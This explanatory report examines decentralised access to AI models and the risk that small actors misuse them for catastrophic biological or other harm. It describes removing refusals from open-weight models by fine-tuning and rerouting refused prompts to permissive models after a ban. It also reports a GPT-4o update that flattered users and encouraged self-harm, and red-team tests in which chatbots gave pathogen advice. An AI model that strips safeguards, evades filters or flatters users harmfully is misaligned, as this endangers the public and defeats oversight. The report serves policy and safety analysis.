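# Decentralised access to powerful AI and the risk of catastrophic misuse by individuals and small groups

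## Model access, safeguards and small actors

Decentralised access to AI means that individuals, small firms and research groups run their own copies of a model as they like, instead of sending requests to a company that keeps the only copy. People disagree about whether the most capable models should be available in this way, because a model that can help a researcher design a vaccine may also help a malicious person design a pathogen, and the two requests can look alike. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, describes five cases of biological work that could have supported weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm.

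People disagree about who should be able to run powerful AI models. Some think anyone should, citing property rights, self-defence, free markets or the danger of leaving so much power with a few companies and governments. Others think access needs limits, since one person or a small group might use such a model to cause mass harm. Much of the disagreement depends on what a person holds when they "have" a model, and on what its developer can do about it afterwards.

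### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine its output, and they start out arbitrary. During training, a computer runs through an enormous body of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. When training stops, the weights stay as they are and contain what the model has learned.

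The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, because its weights are a file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

Hardly anyone has the hardware at home to run the largest open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and published set-ups for running it range from eight top-end processors to 64 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. People without such machines can pay to rent them from a cloud company, or settle for a smaller, weaker model that fits on one processor.

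Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples. It changes an existing model's weights to suit a purpose, such as drafting legal documents, writing up medical notes or working in a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning is cheap because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse certain requests, which makes the refusal part of the weights. They also add filters, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block what looks dangerous. Staff may also investigate suspicious accounts. Training a model to refuse does not erase its dangerous knowledge, so removing the refusal can be enough to get at that knowledge. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data,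 so that the model acquires less dangerous knowledge.

### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposes six levels of model access, from fully closed to fully open, although public debate tends to treat models as either one or the other. Later writers have split or merged these levels to suit their purposes. Five positions on this range matter for misuse.

**Internal use.** Only the developer's staff can run the model. The company can record every use, and can change the model or switch it off at any time. Outsiders can run it only if they steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but cited research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

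With hosted access, the public uses the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the provider's computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the host's machines. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way, but the provider can detect the attempt and cut the customer off.

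A company that hosts an AI model has considerable power to block requests and ban users, but users can evade these controls and keep what they have already made with the model. In one case that Anthropic describes, a platform was passing requests to Claude from virologists in countries where the company does not offer service. An automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and altered the platform to send prompts that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. The platform had also used a service that retained no data, which hid the content of the requests. In another case, a customer used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system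 ran on a local model, so the ban ended Claude's engineering help but did not stop the surveillance.

**Vetted users.** Under this arrangement, usually called trusted access, the developer hosts the model but offers it, or its riskiest capabilities, only to people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how companies' safety policies can lead to trusted access. If tests show that a model has crossed one danger threshold, the company may limit access to verified users, and if it has crossed a higher one, the company may not release it publicly at all. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release because of its cybersecurity capabilities. With trusted access, the developer keeps every power of an ordinary host and also knows whom to hold responsible. But vetting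 cannot make the developer certain of a user's intent. The virologists on that platform had institutional affiliations and a plausible scientific purpose, so a check of credentials alone might well have approved them.

Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights. The developer cannot monitor, alter or withdraw downloaded copies, and if it publishes an improved version, nobody has to adopt it. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it does little to stop users the developer cannot identify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters many casual users, but a determined user will look for a copy elsewhere.

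The developer of a **fully open-source** model publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, and lets people use all of it without restriction. This is much rarer than the loose use of "open-source AI" suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish the weights, data and training code of its national model. The extra material lets outsiders examine how training shaped a model and, with enough money, rebuild it. The developer loses little further control by publishing this material, because releasing the weights already gives up nearly all of it.

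### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing weights differs from the more restricted forms of access in two ways: nobody can reverse it, and users can modify the safeguards.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the first difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and by the time of the paper the model was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from a single site. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have warned people and stopped its own distribution, but existing copies would have kept working.

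A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model's weights by publishing them later, but it cannot undo publication. It therefore has to test the model before release, and the tests have to anticipate things that do not exist yet, such as better fine-tuning methods or new tools that people will attach to the model. Toh and Jain illustrate the difficulty with a model A, which its developer tests and finds acceptable. Other people then fine-tune A, merge it with other models or build it into software that acts on its own. This produces A₁, A₂ and so on, which are shared in turn. The test of A is poor evidence about any of these descendants.

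A person who runs a model on their own machine can leave the filters off and change the weights to remove the model's trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite one research team that undid the safety training of a large Meta model for under $200 of computing. People can also download models that others have already modified. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under a common label for models with their refusals removed. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Researchers are working on training methods that make tampering harder, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that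 the realistic aim is therefore to make removing them burdensome.

Hosted models can also be talked out of their refusals, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The difference in safeguards is one of degree, because a hosted model's provider can monitor and repair its defences, while someone with their own copy of an open model can work on it undisturbed for as long as they like. The difference in recall is one of kind, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model but can't take back copies that other people hold.

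Critics of open-weight models worry that people can use and alter them without asking the developer, but supporters value them for the same reason. A clinic can run such a model on its own computers without sending patient records to a third party. Speakers of a small language can adapt a model to it even if no company would find that profitable. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, independent researchers could study the safety of a system close to the best then available.

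### Small actors and catastrophic misuse

Here, a small actor is an individual or small group without the resources of a state or large organisation. A sophisticated adversary is a state agency or well-funded group that could train or steal a comparable model, or buy access through intermediaries. Withholding a model therefore hinders small actors much more, because they mostly depend on what is available to the public.

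Small actors can be skilled. Zhang separates six attributes of a potential attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. One person can score high on some and low on others. A lone virologist, for example, has knowledge that a rich criminal gang lacks, but not its money or helpers. A model could plausibly give the gang knowledge far more easily than it could give anyone a laboratory, so it makes little sense to assess how dangerous a model is without specifying who is using it.

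It is becoming harder to tell from the quality of an attack who carried it out. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is one company's interpretation of cases it chose because they were notable, so it does not show how common such campaigns are. It does suggest that small actors should be distinguished from sophisticated adversaries by their resources and alternatives rather than by the quality of their attacks.

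Catastrophic misuse means the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or the failure of systems on which a society depends, such as its power supply. Most recorded misuse is not catastrophic in this sense. In cases described by Anthropic, criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passenger records and demanded ransoms. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. These are grave crimes, but police, courts and compensation exist to deal with them, however imperfectly, and societies tolerate many useful technologies that criminals also use. The argument for withholding a model from everyone rests mainly on harms so large that punishment afterwards would matter little.

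The boundary between ordinary crime and catastrophic misuse is not always clear. Extortionists targeting one energy company claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Threatening one firm this way is ordinary crime, but the same control over enough chargers at once might endanger a power grid.

Misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, is a different danger from misuse, in which the model does what a user with harmful aims wants. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, separately from malicious use. Decentralised access may affect both dangers, but the questions about ownership, self-defence and the few malicious people in a large population concern misuse, so misaligned AI is not discussed here.

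### Why the dispute is live in December 2026

It mattered little who could download open-weight models while they were weak, but it matters more now for two reasons. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model now trails the best publicly available closed one by about three months. Developers have also become less sure that their strongest models are harmless without safeguards. Anthropic could say that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they might meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance, and has launched recent models with tighter limits on biological questions. Governments and companies are openly divided over how to respond. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers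 not to prohibit open weights, and days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed part of their case.

Together, these developments mean that models with abilities a company now offers only behind filters and account checks could be available for public download within months. General benchmark scores are a rough guide to how soon this will happen, since a model can match another on average and still lag in virology or hacking.

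## Why a few malicious users among many could be enough

Nearly everyone who downloads a powerful model will want it for ordinary purposes. People who would restrict access to prevent catastrophic misuse accept this but argue that a tiny malicious share of a very large number of users still includes some people, and that with certain tools one person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

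### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a large urn. Each ball is an idea or a technology, and people cannot put it back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

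Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. A government could have closed the physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and people would have hidden some of the materials. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have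 destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance.

Nobody knew before doing the physics that bombs would be hard to make, and nobody knows it about the next discovery either. The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

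- States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of solving problems between states when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

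Easy nukes and the misuse of AI by small actors both belong under Type-1, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for small actors. Bostrom also describes dangers that need no unusual motives. In Type-2a, powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon, for example because whoever strikes first would win. In Type-2b, many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up, as it would if global warming were several times more severe. In Type-0, responsible people cause a disaster they did not foresee, for example by running a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

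The more harm a Type-1 attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years. This difference helps explain why biology dominates the debate about small actors and AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that biology worries him most, because it could be so destructive and is so hard to defend against.

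### The many-users calculation

Suppose N people have access to a technology, and each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that any one person does not is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Users (N) | Annual chance per user (p) | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
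|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 63% | over 99.99% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year depends almost entirely on the product of N and p, which is the expected number of catastrophes a year. Halving either number roughly halves that chance when the product is small, but has little effect when it is well above one. For example, a fall in the product from 5 to 2.5 lowers the chance only from 99% to 92%.

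In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this formula to estimate how long a society with advanced biotechnology might last. To judge how many people could exploit a future genetic technique, he counted the people who had published scientific papers on such techniques over eight years. He found about 1.5 million names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If new methods gave 10,000 people the means to end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of using them in a year, the risk would reach 1% after ten years. With a million such people, each person's annual chance would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk that low, and Sotos doubts that human nature allows it. These figures are not forecasts, because his probabilities are guesses and his model assumes that the weapon never fails,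 but they show how unlikely each person would have to be to use the weapon for the overall risk to stay low.

The chance p that a user causes a catastrophe is the product of four probabilities: that the user intends mass harm, that someone with that intent can prepare an attack, that the preparations escape detection, and that the attack then succeeds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one user in a million has the intent in a given year, one in a hundred of those can prepare an attack, half of them escape detection, and one in ten of the remaining attacks succeeds. Then p is one in two billion, and with a billion users the chance of at least one catastrophe each year would be 39%. If a model raised the share who can prepare an attack from one in a hundred to one in ten, that chance would exceed 99%.

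| Factor | Policies that change it |
|---|---|
| Number of users | Withholding weights, trusted access |
| Intent | Deterrence, work against radicalisation |
| Ability | Refusals and filters, removing dangerous training data, control of laboratory materials |
| Escaping detection | Monitoring of hosted models, police and intelligence work |
| Success of the attack | Outbreak monitoring, vaccines, air filtration, secure software |

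Publishing a model's weights can together raise the number of users, the share of them able to cause catastrophic harm, and the chance that a malicious user escapes detection. It may also help the people who build defences, which would lower the chance of escaping detection.

Small improvements in any factor may reduce the risk less than the formula suggests, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of people motivated to devastate civilisation, would remove only about 5% or 10% of the Type-1 risk. One technology might require a thousand such people to succeed and another only one, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, the outcome changes in only 5% to 10% of cases. The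 same reasoning applies to the number of users. Halving it would do little, but cutting it from a hundred million to ten thousand vetted people could reduce the risk a great deal.

### Do the premises hold?

Users' chances of causing a catastrophe are not independent, because users share the same technology and face the same defences. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology cannot cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands, and that otherwise each of a billion users has a two in a billion chance of causing one each year. The average chance per user is still one in a billion, but the annual risk is 43% instead of 63%, and the cumulative risk never exceeds 50%. The simple formula, which assumes independence, therefore overstates the danger when much of the doubt is about whether such an attack is possible at all.

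Differences between users, by contrast, raise the risk. Sotos notes that catastrophe is certain if one person acquires the necessary skill in order to use it, however harmless everyone else is. Attacks may also inspire imitators. Imitation increases the danger from a weapon like the easy nuke, which devastates civilisation only if hundreds of people use it, but it does not affect the chance of a first attack.

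The risk depends on the ability of people who want to do harm, which may differ from the average. Amodei describes most individual attackers as disturbed people, and suggests that AI might have helped the unskilled ones most. On this view, few people have had both the skill and the intent to kill, and a model could supply the skill to those who already have the intent. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes his phrase "genius in everyone's pocket" for a model that guides a user through making a weapon step by step. Yet Amodei also mentions evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If capable people have often had such motives, something besides a lack of expertise has kept attacks rare.

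*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) treats a biological attack as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete. Suppose that ten state programmes each have a 90% chance of completing any given step, and a million amateurs each have a 10% chance. If they all tried a ten-step attack, we would expect three or four states to succeed and almost certainly no amateurs. If the attack had only two steps, we would expect about eight states and 10,000 amateurs to succeed. The paper's model is more elaborate but shows the same pattern. A powerful actor is the most likely culprit when the chain is long, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as steps are removed.

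Montague (2023) points out, as Sandberg and Nelson themselves acknowledged, that one step much harder than the rest could overturn the conclusion about who is most dangerous. A model that makes the planning easy but leaves the laboratory work as hard as before might not help amateurs much. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes a later article in which Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that AI companies' attention to the lone virus terrorist leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined.

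**The small number of past attempts.** Most of the Swiss life scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* thought the risk of misuse was very low. They pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years and that research had led to only one large-scale misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001. Predictions of danger from amateurs have also been premature. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists the idea that home biologists would equip terrorists as a myth, and cites a 2003 article saying that the home molecular laboratory was not far off.

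This record is reassuring about the past, but it is far too short to show that p is as small as safety with millions of users would require. Suppose that Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors had all had the means to cause a catastrophe for twenty years and none had done so. If p were one in 1.2 million, there would still have been a 5% chance of that clean record. With that p, a million users would bring a 57% chance of catastrophe every year.

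Much therefore depends on why attacks have been rare. The forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes this mostly to technological limits, and holds that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If so, attacks will not stay rare once the technology spreads. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on conversations with experienced laboratory practitioners, who stress practical barriers such as access to facilities. AI lowers some of these barriers, for instance by helping people interpret research, but those that remain may still prevent an attack. A third possibility is that very few people want to kill indiscriminately on such a scale, in which case wider access adds less danger. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* quotes and criticises, accepts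 that such motives are very rare but argues that the number of capable people could grow thousands or millions of times larger. Growth on that scale would outweigh the rarity of the motive, but only if the additional people really could carry out an attack.

**Whether such an invention exists.** Bostrom does not prove that the urn contains a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to cases like easy nukes. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) discusses a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" alongside Bostrom's. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor because engineers build new technologies from existing ones through steps that others can follow. He proposes mapping the possible routes to find the dangerous ones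 in advance. Bostrom partly anticipated this. He modified the metaphor so that a ball's texture gives clues to its colour, and he recommended developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. A map would help only if its makers could foresee the danger and persuade others to stay away from it, and it might show malicious people where to look.

### Bostrom's remedy and its costs

Bostrom thinks that halting technological development everywhere would be unrealistic and disastrous, and that changing people's motives cannot eliminate the apocalyptic residual. For a general defence, he turns to preventive policing that could intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. His extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and flags suspicious behaviour to officers, who can question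 the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Because a single state that refused to take part could shelter an attacker, he says the defence would also need global governance strong enough to make every state comply.

Bostrom admits that these powers could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. States could build the surveillance system and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, but he concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", with a risk that someone activates it. He suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh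 the dangers.

Some critics read Bostrom as simply recommending mass surveillance. A reply in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that he considers it necessary only if a particular kind of black ball exists, such as a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions. The objection is fair but leaves out his argument about timing. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger explain how to misuse it the next, so the surveillance might have to be in place before anyone knew it was needed. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to build the system before knowing whether such a black ball exists.

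Ćirković raises a different problem, that oppression itself creates people who want to destroy civilisation. His example is Ye Wenjie, who invites an alien invasion in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A fictional character is weak evidence for how often this happens. But if surveillance radicalised even a few capable people, it would increase one factor in p while reducing another.

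Bostrom also lists much milder measures, including background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Monitoring a hosted AI model is similarly mild, because the provider sees only what people ask the model. When people run private copies, prevention has to rely more on controlling materials, on defences or on watching those people directly.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

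The calculation so far concerns malicious users, but well-meaning developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to publish weights. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the group will act more often than is best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

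Suppose ten developers have comparable models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Even if the other nine judge correctly, they cannot prevent the publication. If publication would do more good than harm, the same arrangement works well, because the world would miss the benefit only if all ten developers were mistaken.

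Real developers do not fit these assumptions. They use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors overlap and their judgements are not fully independent. They also compete, and a company may publish for commercial advantage even when it has judged the risk correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that independent action is often valuable, and notes that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. One of Bostrom's examples shows why the history is hard to interpret. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. The article's author, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from criticism. As far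 as anyone knows, no private group has ever had a nuclear weapon. But a bomb also needs fissile material, which the article could not supply, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether publishing was wise. A developer who publishes a model's weights can rely on a similar barrier only if the model's most dangerous uses also require something hard to get.

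## Evidence on biological, chemical and terrorist misuse

Biological and chemical weapons require materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to get. Whether AI lowers these barriers for small actors is partly a question of fact. Researchers have tested models' knowledge, asked experts to try to get dangerous answers from them, run trials in which novices work with or without a model, and collected cases of real misuse. The results are mixed. Models outscore specialists on written virology questions, but in a large laboratory trial they gave beginners little or no help in finishing the work.

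### Written tests and expert probing

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, a skill people rarely learn from textbooks alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Novices who used models scored 28%, which was above the experts' average but far below what they would have scored by copying a good model's answers.

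The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), who gave novices eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is good evidence that AI helps untrained people solve biology problems on a computer, but it does not show whether they could do the work in a laboratory.

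Red-teaming, in which experts pose as malicious users, shows what a determined person can get a model to write. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting on biosecurity experts who obtained detailed answers from several chatbots about acquiring, modifying and releasing pathogens. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot's answers included steps he had not thought to ask about. The chatbot's developer later added safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

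An expert tester can tell a workable plan from a plausible bad one and knows what to ask next. Novices often can't do either, so red-teaming probably overstates what most small actors would get from the same chatbot. The companies' reply also has a weakness. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. Researchers can measure that difference by giving one group the internet and another the internet plus a model, then comparing what they achieve.

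### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual filters for dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the laboratory ran 39 four-hour sessions.

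The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble "reverse genetics", the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and laboratories use it to carry genes into cells. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main outcome measure in advance.

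Four people with access to models succeeded in all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production), compared with five people without access.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
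| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio above 1 means that the group with models did better. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least that much advantage if models had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Across all participants, no single task showed a significant difference. The difference in cell culture was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but one significant result can arise by chance when a team makes several comparisons.

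Hong and colleagues devised the pooled analysis after the trial, combining all five tasks because the data were sparse. Their best estimate is that a model raises a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, but the interval runs from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of people with models than without had completed the step. Those with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

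The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. With few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes a dramatic effect from those models unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one.

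Bad advice seems to partly explain the disappointing result. In the DNA task, people using models placed orders sooner than the internet group but got them right no more often, because the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts in *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*. According to Homeland Security News Wire, they found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture.

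Real weapons work would be harder than the trial in some respects, because participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But the trial's models are now old. The group started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and gained GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calls the trial the largest study of its kind to date, which leaves the best laboratory evidence more than a year behind the models people can use today. Better models could correct the wrong advice but would not improve anyone's manual skills.

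### How Anthropic judges its own models

Anthropic's system card (a published safety assessment) for Mythos 5.1 sets out the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. CB-1 matters more for small actors, because CB-2 concerns teams that already have money and facilities.

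Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026 and did the same with Opus 5.5 in September. A company can do this as a precaution, without having shown that a beginner could build a weapon with the model. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5.1 and judged that it does have these capabilities. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, which tested older models on people with hardly any laboratory experience.

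Anthropic has not judged any of these models to be over the CB-2 threshold, but it has become less sure. It called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also decided that Mythos 5.1 was not over the threshold, with some uncertainty, and reached the same decision on Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of the threshold among the year's policy changes.

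Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes from exercises in which experts spent 16 hours with the model on a research problem, with results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers of only superficial relevance and overstated the novelty of small variations on existing work. These results suggest that the model saves experts a great deal of time but does not replace their judgement.

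Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but complains that the company has not said what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic relies on labour-intensive human exercises. The reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026. Such exercises are slow and small, and other researchers can't easily repeat them.

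The verdicts affect what Anthropic releases and to whom. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos models. Fable, the general-release version of each Mythos model, has tighter limits on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

### Recorded misuse

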